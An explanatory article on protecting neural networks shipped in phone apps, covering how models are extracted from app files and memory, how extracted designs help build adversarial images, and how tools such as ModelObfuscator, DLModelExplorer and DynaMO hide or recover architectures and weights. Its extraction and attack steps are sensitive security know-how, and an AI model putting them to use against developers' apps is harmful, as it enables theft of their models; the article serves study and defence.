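# Hiding a neural network's design: architecture obfuscation and code obfuscation

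## What a model's design is and how it is read from an unprotected app

Neural network obfuscation disguises a network's design without changing its outputs. It matters most to companies whose networks run outside their own servers. A phone app that recognises faces, scans documents or retouches photographs often includes its network, because running the network on the phone keeps users' data private and works without an internet connection. Anyone who installs the app, including a competitor, then has a copy of the network.

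There are two ways to hide a neural network's design. Architecture obfuscation changes the model file, the program or the hardware activity so that an observer reads a different network from the real one. Code obfuscation makes the program that runs the network hard to read. Both rely on function-preserving changes, which leave the output the same for every input.

### A small network, written out

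A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a list of scores, through a series of computing steps called operators. The network below sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. A shape such as 32 × 32 × 3 gives the height, width and number of channels. A colour picture has three channels, for red, green and blue.

| Step | Operator | Input shape | Output shape | Learned numbers |
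|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution, 16 filters of 3 × 3 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 32 × 32 × 16 | 448 |
| 2 | Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 × 16 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 0 |
| 3 | Convolution, 32 filters of 3 × 3 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 4,640 |
| 4 | Convolution, 32 filters of 3 × 3 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 9,248 |
| 5 | Addition of the outputs of steps 3 and 4 | 16 × 16 × 32, twice | 16 × 16 × 32 | 0 |
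| 6 | Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8 × 8 × 32 | 0 |
| 7 | Fully connected layer | 8 × 8 × 32 | 10 | 20,490 |
| 8 | Softmax | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A convolution slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture and produces one output channel per filter. Each filter in step 1 covers 3 × 3 pixels in three channels, so it has 27 numbers plus one constant, and the sixteen filters have 448 numbers in total. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the height and width. The fully connected layer multiplies each of its 2,048 inputs by a separate number for each of the ten classes, and softmax rescales the ten results into probabilities.

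Training sets the network's weights, the 34,826 numbers in the last column. The rest of the design is the architecture, which consists of the layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. A computational graph records which operators run and which outputs feed which inputs. Here, each step feeds the next, and step 3 also feeds step 5 directly. Such shortcuts, called residual connections, are very common in image networks.

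A model's weights reveal much of its architecture. Step 3 stores its filters as an array of 32 × 3 × 3 × 16 numbers, and an array of that shape almost certainly belongs to a convolution with 16 input channels and 32 output channels. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023) warn in *ModelObfuscator*, a paper on disguising phone models, that an attacker can guess what a layer does from the shape of its parameters alone. Anyone who wants to hide the layers therefore has to hide or alter the weights too.

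Real neural networks on phones are larger than this one, though often not by much. In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) extracted models from popular Android apps and found a median file size of 1.6 megabytes. The models that used convolutions had a median of five. Phones now also run language models, such as the mobile versions of Google's Gemma 4, which Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mention in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for on-device models.

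### What a competitor gains, and where the design shows

The most obvious gain from stealing a model is the money saved by not having to develop one. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) estimated this saving for a model built from a collection of 750,000 images. Labelling the images would cost at least $9,000, storage and rented computing $38,040 a year, and five engineers $725,000 a year, for a total of $772,040. Buying a licence is cheaper but still expensive. The face-recognition supplier Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one that works offline.

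These sums are for a complete model. A competitor who learns only the architecture must still gather data and train the model, but saves whatever time the engineers spent choosing and tuning the layers during their year of work. Salaries make up 94 percent of the estimate, so this saving could be large, but Sun and colleagues do not estimate it separately.

Knowing the design also helps an attacker fool the network. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network answer wrongly. The most effective methods for finding one use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. Calculating the gradient requires both the layers and the weights. An attacker without them can build a substitute model, a network that imitates the target, and find adversarial examples that fool the substitute and may also fool the target. Knowing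 the architecture makes it easier to find a good substitute. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that matched the networks in apps to the similar public networks that developers had adapted them from. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps.

A network's design can show in four places:

- the model file that ships with the app
- the compiled program, if the developer has turned the network into machine code
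- the hardware, whose timing, memory traffic and power use vary with the layers
- the outputs, which an attacker can collect by feeding in many inputs

Zhou and colleagues judge that attackers can rarely reconstruct a model exactly from its outputs or hardware measurements. A readable model file contains the original model, so an attacker would naturally start there.

### Reading the file

Phone apps come as a single package, which free tools can unpack. The model is usually a separate file inside, and its suffix may identify it. For example, ".tflite" marks a model for TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT), Google's inference library for phones. An inference library loads a model file and runs it.

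Suffixes are an unreliable guide. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common suffix in two of the app stores they studied was the generic ".bin". They therefore also looked at folder names, ignored files under 8 kilobytes and required the app to contain an inference library. A file's contents are more reliable than its suffix because the major formats have recognisable markers. LiteRT files, for example, have a fixed four-character identifier near the start.

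Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* why model files are much easier to read than ordinary software. Developers normally compile a program, so users receive only machine instructions. A model file instead holds a description of the network, which an inference library interprets. The library implements a limited set of standard operators, and most such libraries are open source. Anyone who has the library's code can use it to parse the file.

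LiteRT has a published schema that defines every field in the model file. As Zhou and colleagues describe, a standard tool can use this schema to convert the model into readable text. For the small network above, the text would give the complete design, listing each operator with its type, its settings, and references to the arrays it reads and writes, followed by the shapes and contents of those arrays.

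The published schema is also enough to convert a phone model back into an editable form without the tool that Google once supplied for this and withdrew over security concerns. *THEMIS* (2025), a system for marking the ownership of phone models, generates program classes from the schema, reads every value of an extracted model into them and writes out a new file that its user can edit.

Guyomard and two colleagues at the company Skyld AI carried out the whole procedure on SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 and that the Google Messages app uses to blur nude images. They searched the service's downloaded files and recognised a LiteRT model by its identifier. The input shape of 1 × 224 × 224 × 3 suggested that the model takes one colour picture at a time. Its graph contained residual connections like those in ResNet, a family of image classifiers. It had four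 outputs, each passed through a function that converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and explicit pictures raised some of them above 0.5. From this the researchers inferred that the model assigns several independent labels, and which error measure its makers had probably used in training.

Two obstacles remained, neither meant as protection. LiteRT does not compute gradients, so the model was converted to a format that supports them. The model also stored its weights as small integers to save space. Each integer *w_q* comes with a scale *s* and a zero point *z*, and the formula *w* ≈ *s*(*w_q* − *z*) closely approximates the original weight *w*. The converted network was good enough for building adversarial images against the model in the app.

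### Why encryption at rest is not enough

A developer can encrypt the model file so the package holds only scrambled bytes. This defeats static analysis, the study of a file or program without running it. But the inference library cannot compute with encrypted data, so the app has to decrypt the model before using it, which leaves an unencrypted copy in the memory of a device the attacker controls.

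Taking the model from memory calls for dynamic instrumentation, which adds probes to a running program to record or alter what it computes. Sun and colleagues built a deliberately simple tool that does this. By default, it waits until the app is about to release the memory that held the model, because decryption is complete by then and apps seldom erase the data first. This default captured 12 of the 15 models they list in detail. One lending app encrypted each model, bundled the results and encrypted the bundle again, but the unencrypted models still appeared in memory.

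Of 82 apps with protected models, Sun and colleagues got the machine-learning feature running in 29 and extracted models from 18 of those (62 percent, although their paper gives 66). Because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, those 18 apps exposed the models of 347 apps. The rate excludes the 53 apps whose feature never started, in some cases because registration required a local phone number or bank account. A competitor targeting a particular app would find ways around such obstacles.

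*THEMIS* later applied the same approach to several apps with less success, failing on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some models were recovered without the information needed to prepare their inputs. Other apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, and the tool captured buffers with no valid model. Encryption seems to stop much of an automatic sweep, but it is less clear that it stops someone who studies a single app by hand. When the default method failed on a document-scanning app that also hid its decryption code, Sun and colleagues investigated manually and found the models in a dump of the app's memory.

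Some companies seem to have known this. The researchers contacted twelve vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two of the five had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for hardware support.

An attacker may not need the model file. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds the functions an app uses to call its own model, then calls them with inputs the attacker chooses. The tool worked in 1,250 of 1,511 apps. Here too, encryption helped, as the tool succeeded in only 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models, compared with 940 of the 1,025 that used a custom file format. Hiding the architecture does not prevent this kind of reuse, which gives the attacker free use of the network inside the app without revealing its architecture.

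### How many apps ship readable models

Three surveys have counted readable models in app stores, using different definitions of protection. Xu and colleagues treat a model in a custom format as encrypted. Sun and colleagues count a model as protected only if it is encrypted, which they detect by measuring how random the file's bytes are, with a threshold of 7.99 out of 8. Ren and colleagues use the same threshold but count custom formats separately.

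| Survey | Apps sampled | Apps with on-device models | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 from Google Play, September 2018 | 211 | 81% of 120 models |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 from Google Play and two Chinese stores, published 2020 | 1,468 | 41% of apps |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 from Google Play, as of September 2021 | 1,511 | 61% of 15,435 models; 27% of apps |

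The share of apps with unprotected models, 41 percent, is low in large part because of the Chinese stores. On Google Play alone, Sun and colleagues found that only 26 percent of apps with on-device models protected them. They also count 4,254 unprotected models out of 6,522, which is 65 percent, but the paper reports 77 percent.

The first and last rows are the easiest to compare, because both cover Google Play and both leave custom formats out of the readable share. That share fell from 81 to 61 percent in three years. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because Xu and colleagues could classify only the models they extracted, and they extracted none from two thirds of their apps. Most of the shift was to custom formats rather than encryption. Ren and colleagues found 37 percent of models in custom formats and 2 percent encrypted.

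Another study from 2024 covered about 210,000 Android apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of the field by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), lists the study's extraction rate as 48.81 percent overall and 33.83 percent when each distinct model is counted once.

The newest count covers an operating system instead of third-party apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple's system software and two devices, and found plaintext weights in 368 of them (32 percent). Their test for plaintext is generous, and some files passed it on samples in which every number was the same. Apple compiles its models into bundles in a custom format for which no public decompiler exists, yet the team converted 155 of the 855 bundles it examined into a form that standard tools can load and run.

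### What trade secret law protects

The law only partly protects a company against a competitor who buys the product and takes it apart. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue over a secret acquired by "improper means". Its definitions (18 U.S.C. § 1839) say that these include breach of a duty to maintain secrecy but not reverse engineering. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) is similar. Article 3 allows a person to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is on the market or lawfully in that person's possession, unless a valid duty, such as a contract term, forbids it. Both laws protect information only if its holder has tried to keep it secret. The US statute requires "reasonable measures" and the directive "reasonable steps under the circumstances", and neither lists what is sufficient. The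 information also must not be readily available by proper means (US) or to people who normally deal with such information (EU). A company that ships a plaintext model file any customer can open seems to have a weak case on both requirements. Encryption or obfuscation would at least give it a protective measure to cite, though neither law mentions them.

### Obfuscation, encryption and a yardstick

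Encryption makes a model file unreadable to anyone without the key, but the protection ends when the app decrypts the model. Obfuscation leaves the file working but is meant to make it misleading or hard to interpret, so a copy taken from memory is still disguised. Watermarking doesn't hide the model, but it can help an owner identify a stolen copy. *THEMIS* adjusts some of a model's weights so that inputs with a secret pattern receive labels chosen in advance, and an owner who suspects a copy can test for those labels. This may prove a theft, but only after it has happened. An app can also run the network inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest of the device cannot read. Speed is the main obstacle, because code inside a TEE cannot easily use the phone's graphics processor. Of the apps with on-device models that Sun and colleagues found,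 54 percent used that processor.

Some developers already practised a mild form of obfuscation in 2018. Of the 120 models that Xu and colleagues classified, 24 were unencrypted but had lost their meaningful text, such as layer names. To judge whether a change of this kind achieves anything, it helps to borrow from research on ordinary software. Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low, in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), and a follow-up paper the next year, proposed four criteria:

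- **Potency** is how much harder the change makes the program for a human reader. If *E* is some measure of complexity, the potency of turning program *P* into *P′* is *E*(*P′*)/*E*(*P*) − 1.
- **Resilience** is how well the change withstands an automatic tool built to undo it. It counts both the effort of writing the tool and the time and memory that the tool needs to run.
- **Stealth** is how closely the added material resembles what was there before.
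- **Cost** is the extra time and memory that the changed program uses.

Deleting the layer names adds no computation when the network runs, and no tool can recover the deleted names. But the potency of this change is low, because the array of 32 × 3 × 3 × 16 numbers still shows that step 3 of the small network is a convolution. Adding operators raises the potency. If the developer inserts ten additions that each add an array of zeros, the output stays the same and the graph more than doubles in length. However, the stealth is poor because real networks have little reason to add zeros, and the resilience is poor because a short script can find and delete every addition with an all-zero input.

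## ModelObfuscator: rewriting the model file and its library

A script can strip the useless additions out of the small network because a LiteRT file labels every addition as an addition. ModelObfuscator, a tool Zhou and colleagues presented in 2023, removes such labels. It replaces the standard operators in a TensorFlow Lite file with randomly named ones, moves the weights out of the file, and builds a modified inference library that can run the result. The developer ships the new file and library together, and the app gives the same outputs as before.

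### How attackers use a stolen model file

Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who has the app package and can unpack it with ordinary tools. The attacker might convert the model into a format that supports gradients, or read the layers and weights directly from the file's bytes. The attacker might also find the public network the developer started from, which makes converting the app's model unnecessary.

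Huang and Chen (2022) automated this third method in *Smart App Attack*, and theirs is the attack that succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. It works because developers often take a public network already trained on a large, general collection of pictures, replace its last layer and train the result on their own pictures. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, had already matched app models to public ones on TensorFlow Hub, an online model collection, and fooled all ten apps in their experiment.

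To find the public original, Smart App Attack writes each network as a sequence with one element per layer, giving the layer's name, output shape and number type. It then computes the edit distance *D*, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. The structural similarity is (*L* − *D*)/*L*, where *L* is the total number of layers in the two networks. Huang and Chen set the threshold for a match at 80 percent after a pilot study of real apps. This is fairly lenient because *L* counts the layers of both networks, so two networks of equal length can differ in 40 percent of their layers and still match.

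The attack next compares the weights, layer by layer. It divides the length of the longest run of layers with identical weights by the total number of layers. In one example, a developer keeps 154 of the 156 layers of MobileNetV2, a public image network, so the result is 98.72 percent. The attacker now knows which layers the developer retrained, and can train a substitute model from the same public network in the same way. The substitute only has to distinguish one class, such as stop signs, from one other class. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to make adversarial pictures and shows them to the app.

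In a test on a flower classifier built from MobileNetV2, pictures made this way fooled the target 36 percent of the time. The rate rose to 44 percent when the substitute's second class was the one the target most often confused with the first. Pictures made with the unmodified public network fooled the target only 14 percent of the time, so knowing how the developer had adapted that network helped. Real apps were sometimes easier to fool. A skin-cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered pictures, and an app that reads banknotes aloud for blind users misclassified 28 of 50.

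Huang and Chen started with 63,112 apps and found TensorFlow Lite models in 394. They set aside 280 that used only Google's standard vision models. Of the remaining 114, 53 had adapted a public network. The attack failures they explain were not caused by hidden layers. Some apps lacked a file listing the class names, and for rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, there were too few pictures to train a substitute. The defences they suggest include hiding layer names, which is ModelObfuscator's first step.

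### How a rewritten file can still run

A LiteRT file identifies each standard operator by a number. In the schema that TensorFlow (2017) published for the format, 3 means a convolution and 32 means a custom operator, for which the developer supplies the code. Standard operators have fixed fields for their settings, while a custom operator has a name and a block of settings in any form the developer chooses.

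According to TensorFlow's developer guide *Custom operators*, the inference library runs an operator by looking up its name in a table and calling the functions registered there. One function works out the shape of the output, and another does the calculation. If the name is missing from the table, the library stops with an error. The ordinary library therefore can't run a model file that contains invented operators, so the developer has to supply one with those operators registered.

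ModelObfuscator produces the matching pair in three steps:

1. It parses the original model, extracting the layers, their connections, settings and weights, and finds the library source code that each layer uses.
2. It rewrites the description of the network and generates new source code to match.
3. It assembles the new model file and recompiles the library with the new code included.

During the second step, the tool also writes a cache file, which guides the building of the library and stays on the developer's computer. Zhou and colleagues argue that without this file, an attacker has to reverse-engineer the compiled library, which takes considerable manual effort.

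### One convolution through five changes

The table shows how step 3 of the small network, a convolution, appears in the file before and after the first three changes.

| Entry | Original file | Rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| Operator code | 3 (convolution) | 32 (custom) |
| Operator name | None | Tozwyu |
| Settings | Padding, stride and others, in fixed fields | Randomised |
| Inputs | Output of step 2, filters, constants | Output of step 2 |
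| Filters | 32 × 3 × 3 × 16 array | Absent |
| Constants | 32 numbers | Absent |
| Output shape | 16 × 16 × 32 | 32 × 32 × 16 |

**Renaming** replaces the operator's name with a random string, such as Tozwyu. The tool copies the library's source code for a convolution and puts the new name in the copy. Every layer gets its own name, so steps 3 and 4, both convolutions with 32 filters, no longer look related. The renamed copy does the same arithmetic as the original.

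**Parameter encapsulation** moves the weights into that copied code. A simple layer calculates *Y* = σ(*W*ᵀ*X* + *b*), where *X* is the input, *W* the weights, *b* the constants and σ a fixed function applied to each result. The original file contains *W* and *b*. The rewritten file shows only *Y* = *g*(*X*), with no information about *g*, and the library supplies *W* and *b* for the same calculation. This also removes the array of filters from the file, whose shape would otherwise reveal step 3.

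**False output shapes**, which Zhou and colleagues call neural structure obfuscation, misstate the size of each layer's output in the model file. The tool can choose the shapes at random or set them all to the largest. In the small network, the largest output is the 32 × 32 × 16 result of step 1, so the second option would list that shape for every layer. The modified library ignores the listed shapes when it calculates the outputs, so the change affects only the file.

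**Shortcut injection** adds false connections. The tool picks two layers at random and adds the output of one to the input list of the other. If it picks steps 1 and 3, the convolution in step 3 appears to receive data from step 1 as well as step 2. The small network already has a real shortcut from step 3 to step 5, and someone reading the file cannot tell which shortcut is real. The code for step 3 never uses the extra input, so this change too affects only the file.

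**Extra layer injection** adds false operators. For example, the tool might place one called Ypxumu between steps 1 and 3, taking its input from step 1 and adding its output to step 3's input list. This is the only change that adds computation when the network runs, because the false layer has to produce an output of some shape even though step 3 does not use it.

The 2023 paper is not quite clear on whether the false layers run, since it also describes the library as ignoring them. But its memory measurements fit with the layers running. The models used an average of 64.5 megabytes with no false shortcuts or layers, 64.4 with 30 false shortcuts, and 81.9 with 30 false layers. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by most of the same team, confirms that the extra layers take part in the computation.

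The paper also describes false shapes and false shortcuts as the weakest of the five changes, because neither affects the computation. An attacker can run the model and use a function that TensorFlow Lite provides to check the real size of the data passing between layers. To expose a false shortcut, the attacker can remove it and see whether the model still works.

At least one inference framework includes a simpler tool of this kind. MindSpore's *Model Obfuscation Tool* hides the operator types in a model file and adds nodes and edges to its graph. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how many it adds. The obfuscated model runs on MindSpore's own library, provided the developer enabled support for it when compiling the library.

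### How much the file changes

Zhou and colleagues tested ModelObfuscator on ten models. Two came from Android apps, one for recognising fruit and one for diagnosing skin cancer. The other eight were public networks from TensorFlow Hub, including MobileNet, which classifies images, and MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single picture.

The ten original files contained 510 layers but only 50 operator names, because layers of the same type share a name. After obfuscation there were 510 names, one per layer. The number of arrays listed in the files fell from 1,345 to 534, since the weights were gone. The researchers made this comparison by reading the obfuscated files with a standard parsing tool, so the files were still readable, though they had lost most of their meaning.

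A separate test measured how much false shortcuts and false layers disguise a model's graph, in which each layer is a node. It used a graph kernel, which scored the similarity of two graphs from 0 to 1. The average similarity between an obfuscated model and its original was 0.86 with 10 shortcuts and 10 layers added, 0.74 with 20 of each, and 0.67 with 30 of each. Large networks changed least. MiDaS still scored 0.92 with 30 of each, while LeNet, a very small network for reading digits, scored 0.60 with only 10 of each.

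The researchers also measured how similar the ten original models are to each other. They describe 0.50 to 0.95 as the normal range for different models, and conclude that with 20 additions of each kind, an attacker would struggle to identify the right original by its structure. The averages give this some support, since the mean similarity over all 45 pairs of originals is 0.67, the same as the similarity that remains after 30 additions.

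But 14 of the 45 pairs fall outside the "normal range". LeNet scores 0.20 or less against seven of the other models, and seven pairs score 0.97 or more. The fruit model and MobileNet score 0.98, and MNASNet and EfficientNet score 0.99. Some of these models may be related. Huang and Chen traced the model in a skin-cancer app to the first version of MobileNet, and if the fruit and skin-cancer models here also come from it, their high scores are correct. MNASNet and EfficientNet, however, are separately published image networks, and the measure barely distinguishes them.

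A similarity score is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker would fail. A more useful test would be whether the original still ranks first when an attacker compares the obfuscated model with many public models, but the researchers did not test this with their similarity measure. The scores also apply only if the attacker leaves all the false connections in place.

### What the attack tools could still recover

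The researchers then ran five existing tools on the models. Three convert TensorFlow Lite files to other formats, one extracts the structure and weights from the file's bytes, and the last is Smart App Attack. The table shows how many of the ten models each tool succeeded on.

| Tool | No obfuscation | Renaming only | Parameter encapsulation only | All five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-ONNX | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
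| TFLite2ONNX | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFLite2TF | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Byte-level parser | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smart App Attack | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The first four rows show complete success on an easy test. Each of the five changes alone stopped all four tools, even renaming, which leaves every weight in the file for a person to examine. The tools failed because they only handle standard files, much as the ordinary library stops when it reaches an unknown operator.

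Smart App Attack was a harder test because it looks for resemblance and does not need to convert the file. Renaming, false shapes, false shortcuts and false layers each left all eight matches intact when used alone. The renaming result is odd because, in Huang and Chen's description, two layers match only if their names do. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack uses structure and weights together, so the untouched weights were presumably enough to identify the original. Hiding the weights cut the matches to two, and only the combination of changes removed them all. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a developer has to disguise both the structure and the weights.

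All five tools were written before ModelObfuscator existed, so the tests give some evidence of what Collberg calls potency but almost none of resilience. The stealth is also poor, because a file made entirely of custom operators with meaningless names is plainly obfuscated, and an attacker who sees it will know to look at the library.

### Why the gradient attacks failed

The paper also reports that ModelObfuscator defeats FGSM, BIM and PGD, three well-known methods for making adversarial examples. All three need gradients, so the researchers first converted the original models to PyTorch, a framework that can calculate them, and all three methods then worked. The converters could not read the obfuscated files, so the methods had no gradients to use.

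Zhou and colleagues claim only that attackers cannot generate these attacks with existing tools. Their experiment doesn't support a broader claim, because it stopped at the conversion, before anyone tried to calculate a gradient. It therefore repeats the finding that converters reject unknown operators. The network is still the same function, with the same gradients, so an attacker who recovers the layers and weights another way can rebuild the network in PyTorch and calculate them.

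Huang and colleagues have automated much of that rebuilding for ordinary phone models. Their two tools, REOM and TIM, convert models that can only produce outputs into versions that support gradients. TIM also recovers operator settings that the phone format strips out. With an obfuscated file, an attacker would first have to identify the real operators and find the weights, which is a reverse-engineering problem rather than a gradient problem.

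### What the protection costs

ModelObfuscator does not reduce accuracy. The researchers ran each of the ten models on 1,000 random inputs before and after applying all the changes, with 30 false shortcuts and 30 false layers, and the outputs were identical.

The slowdown was also small. With 20 additions of each kind, the average time for 1,000 inputs rose from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds, or about 1 percent. The fruit model even became slightly faster, which may be because encapsulated weights need less preparation. But the researchers took these measurements on an Intel Xeon workstation, not a phone. Google's *LiteRT Custom Op Dispatcher API* describes custom operators as operations for the main processor. If renamed layers can't use a phone's graphics processor, the slowdown could be far larger for the many apps that rely on one. The same page lists the older way of registering custom operators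 as deprecated, so a tool that depends on that method would need updating.

Average memory use rose from 62.2 to 74.8 megabytes, or 20 percent, again with 20 additions of each kind. The increase was 60 percent for the fruit model but only 7 percent for MiDaS, because each false layer needs space for its output however small the real network is. These are peak figures for a setup that keeps every intermediate result in memory, so an app that discards results as it goes may need less.

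The most visible drawback is increased storage. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the library grew by more than the files shrank. The net increase ranged from 3.2 megabytes for the fruit model to 59.8 megabytes for MiDaS. The researchers measured this on the Python version of the library, which was originally 183 megabytes, and expect similar growth in other versions.

The ModelObfuscator paper attributes the library's growth to renaming, which adds a separate copy of the operator's code for every layer, and it lists the same growth for renaming alone as for all five changes together. It is hard to see how that can be right if encapsulation also moves the weights into the library. The growth follows the size of the model more closely than the number of layers. In every case the library gained between 1.6 and 2.2 times what the model file lost, and it grew more for LeNet, which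 has only a handful of layers, than for the much deeper SqueezeNet. The weights therefore seem to account for much of the increase.

For developers who can't apply every change, Zhou and colleagues suggest renaming and parameter encapsulation first, since these stop most existing tools. False shapes and shortcuts suit apps where speed matters most, because they add no computation. When app size matters, the researchers advise limiting how many layers get their own name.

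### The library and the outputs

The weights stay in the app package, but ModelObfuscator moves them from the model file, which anyone can parse, to a compiled library, which takes more skill to read. Zhou and colleagues recommend protecting that library with ordinary code obfuscation, but they leave this to the developer and did not test it. How well ModelObfuscator hides a network therefore depends heavily on how well the developer protects the library.

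The random names give limited protection, because the library has to use them too, and an attacker can follow them from the file to the code. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues exploited this with DLModelExplorer, a tool that reads the real weights while the network runs. In their survey, Huang and colleagues regard this as a general limit on obfuscation for phone models, because whatever the developer hides has to be put back together before the network can give the right answer.

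Like other ways of hiding the architecture, ModelObfuscator does not stop a competitor from copying the file and the library together and using them unchanged. Zhou and colleagues exclude attacks that train a substitute on a model's outputs, which they consider less effective than attacks with access to the layers and weights. The tool does not change the model's outputs, so such an attacker would not notice that the developer had used it.

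## Watching the obfuscated model run, and DynaMO's reply

An attacker who can't understand an obfuscated model file can still run it. The app has to give correct answers on the attacker's phone, so the modified inference library must find the right code for each randomly named operator and pass that code the true weights. In a 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues presented DLModelExplorer, a tool that records this information while networks obfuscated by ModelObfuscator run. They also proposed DynaMO, a new form of obfuscation meant to defeat the tool.

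### Why the library gives the network away

ModelObfuscator's random names still link the file to the library. TensorFlow Lite's source code groups each operator's functions under its name, so the name Tozwyu in the file leads an attacker to the function that does Tozwyu's calculation.

Before computing a convolution, the library has to build an array of its weights in memory. It builds these arrays the same way for every type of operator, and because TensorFlow Lite is open source, an attacker knows which function to look for. Where the developer stored the weights makes no difference, because even if they were scattered across the library, it would have to join the pieces before using them.

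Other ways of keeping the true model out of the file have the same weakness. Some apps download the model each time they need it and never store it, but Guyomard and colleagues point out that an attacker can capture it as the inference library loads it. One MindSpore method changes the network's calculation, and the app passes extra arguments to restore it. Zhou and colleagues call this "half-dynamic" and note that the app must contain the arguments, so an attacker who unpacks the app can find them.

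Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, make a similar argument about networks that run in Python programs. Their tool, ZEN, reconstructs a network from a snapshot of the computer's memory. They argue that renaming layers and adding dummy code would not stop it, because the program must still call the standard operators in libraries such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for graphics processors. ZEN traced all 21 networks it was tested on to the public models behind them, even when developers had customised up to 83.3 percent of a network.

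These methods require the attacker to control the device. Huang and colleagues consider this a realistic assumption when attackers run the app on their own equipment, which is all a competitor needs to do, but a much stronger one when they target someone else's phone.

### How DLModelExplorer recovers a network

DLModelExplorer is built on Pin, Intel's framework for dynamic instrumentation. It generates inputs of the size the model expects, runs the model and traces which functions the library calls. It uses the operators' names to find the code that does each calculation.

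The tool then adds a probe where that code builds the weight array, and the probe copies the weights to a separate file during the next run. For step 3 of the small network, the probe would record the 32 × 3 × 3 × 16 array that ModelObfuscator had removed from the model file. The tool collects settings such as the stride in much the same way.

To find injected operators, the tool replaces one operator's calculation with a step that copies its input to its output, then runs the model again and checks whether the final output has changed. Step 3 is real, so replacing it would change the class scores. The scores would stay the same if the tool replaced Ypxumu, the false layer that ModelObfuscator put between steps 1 and 3, because step 3 doesn't use Ypxumu's output.

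The tool still has to work out what each real operator does. Only a few common types have weights, and their output shapes differ even when their inputs and weights have the same shapes. For a convolution, the output height is

*H*_out = ⌊(*H*_in + 2*P* − *D*(*K* − 1) − 1)/*S* + 1⌋

Here *K* is the filter's height, *P* is the number of rows of padding at each edge, *S* is the stride (how far the filter moves each time) and *D* is the dilation (the spacing between the filter's numbers). The brackets mean rounding down. Step 3 has *K* = 3 and *P*, *S* and *D* equal to 1, so an input height of 16 gives (16 + 2 − 2 − 1)/1 + 1 = 16, which matches the real output. A fully connected layer would have produced a plain list of numbers instead.

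Operators such as softmax have no weights to examine, so the tool records an input and the resulting output, then tries standard operators on the same input until one gives the same output. It also has to guess any settings those operators take.

Zhou and colleagues tested the tool on the same ten models they had used for ModelObfuscator. It extracted 98.76 percent of the weight arrays, counting an array as extracted only if every number was within 0.0001 of the original. It correctly classified 99.89 percent of operators as real or injected, with all the errors in one model, and correctly named 98.39 percent of those it classified as real. It needed at most 2*n* runs for a network with *n* operators, and the whole process took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

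The researchers also report a structure similarity of 0.98, which is essentially the share of operators that the tool both sorted and named correctly. This score does not measure whether the connections are right, and it is not comparable with the graph-kernel scores in the ModelObfuscator paper.

A second team, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), has since obtained almost the same extraction rate. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, they ran DLModelExplorer on six image networks protected with ModelObfuscator and extracted 97.76 percent of the weights.

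The attack depends on names because the tool searches for them to find the operators' code and the function that builds the weight arrays. If a developer removed or scrambled the names in the compiled library, an attacker would need another way to find this code. This would probably slow the attack rather than prevent it, because the library would still have to build the arrays.

### Scaling one operator and correcting another

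DynaMO tries to keep some of the true weights from ever appearing in memory. A simple method would be to multiply an operator's weights by a secret number *a*, then divide the operator's output by *a* at the start of the next operator. But ordinary operators don't have this division, so an attacker could notice it, read *a* and restore the weights.

DynaMO avoids the extra step by multiplying one operator's weights by *a* and dividing a later operator's weights by *a*. Both operators then run ordinary code, and the numbers passing between them are *a* times their true values.

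The exact rule covers a chain of *n* linear layers, in which layer *i* calculates *X*ᵢ = *W*ᵢᵀ*X*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ. DynaMO makes three replacements:

- *W*₁ becomes *aW*₁
- *W*ₙ becomes *W*ₙ/*a*
- *b*ᵢ becomes *ab*ᵢ in every layer except the last

The first layer now produces *aX*₁. Each middle layer receives an input scaled by *a*, adds its constant, also scaled by *a*, and outputs *aX*ᵢ. The last layer's weights cancel the factor, and the layer then adds its original constant *b*ₙ.

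Suppose one layer multiplies by 2 and adds 1, and the next multiplies by 3 and adds 4. An input of 5 becomes 11 and then 37. With *a* = 0.5, the first layer multiplies by 1 and adds 0.5, which gives 5.5. The second multiplies by 6 and adds 4, which again gives 37. Dividing the last constant by *a* as well would give 41. Zhou and colleagues state the rule correctly but make this mistake when they explain it. Song and colleagues prove the correct version layer by layer.

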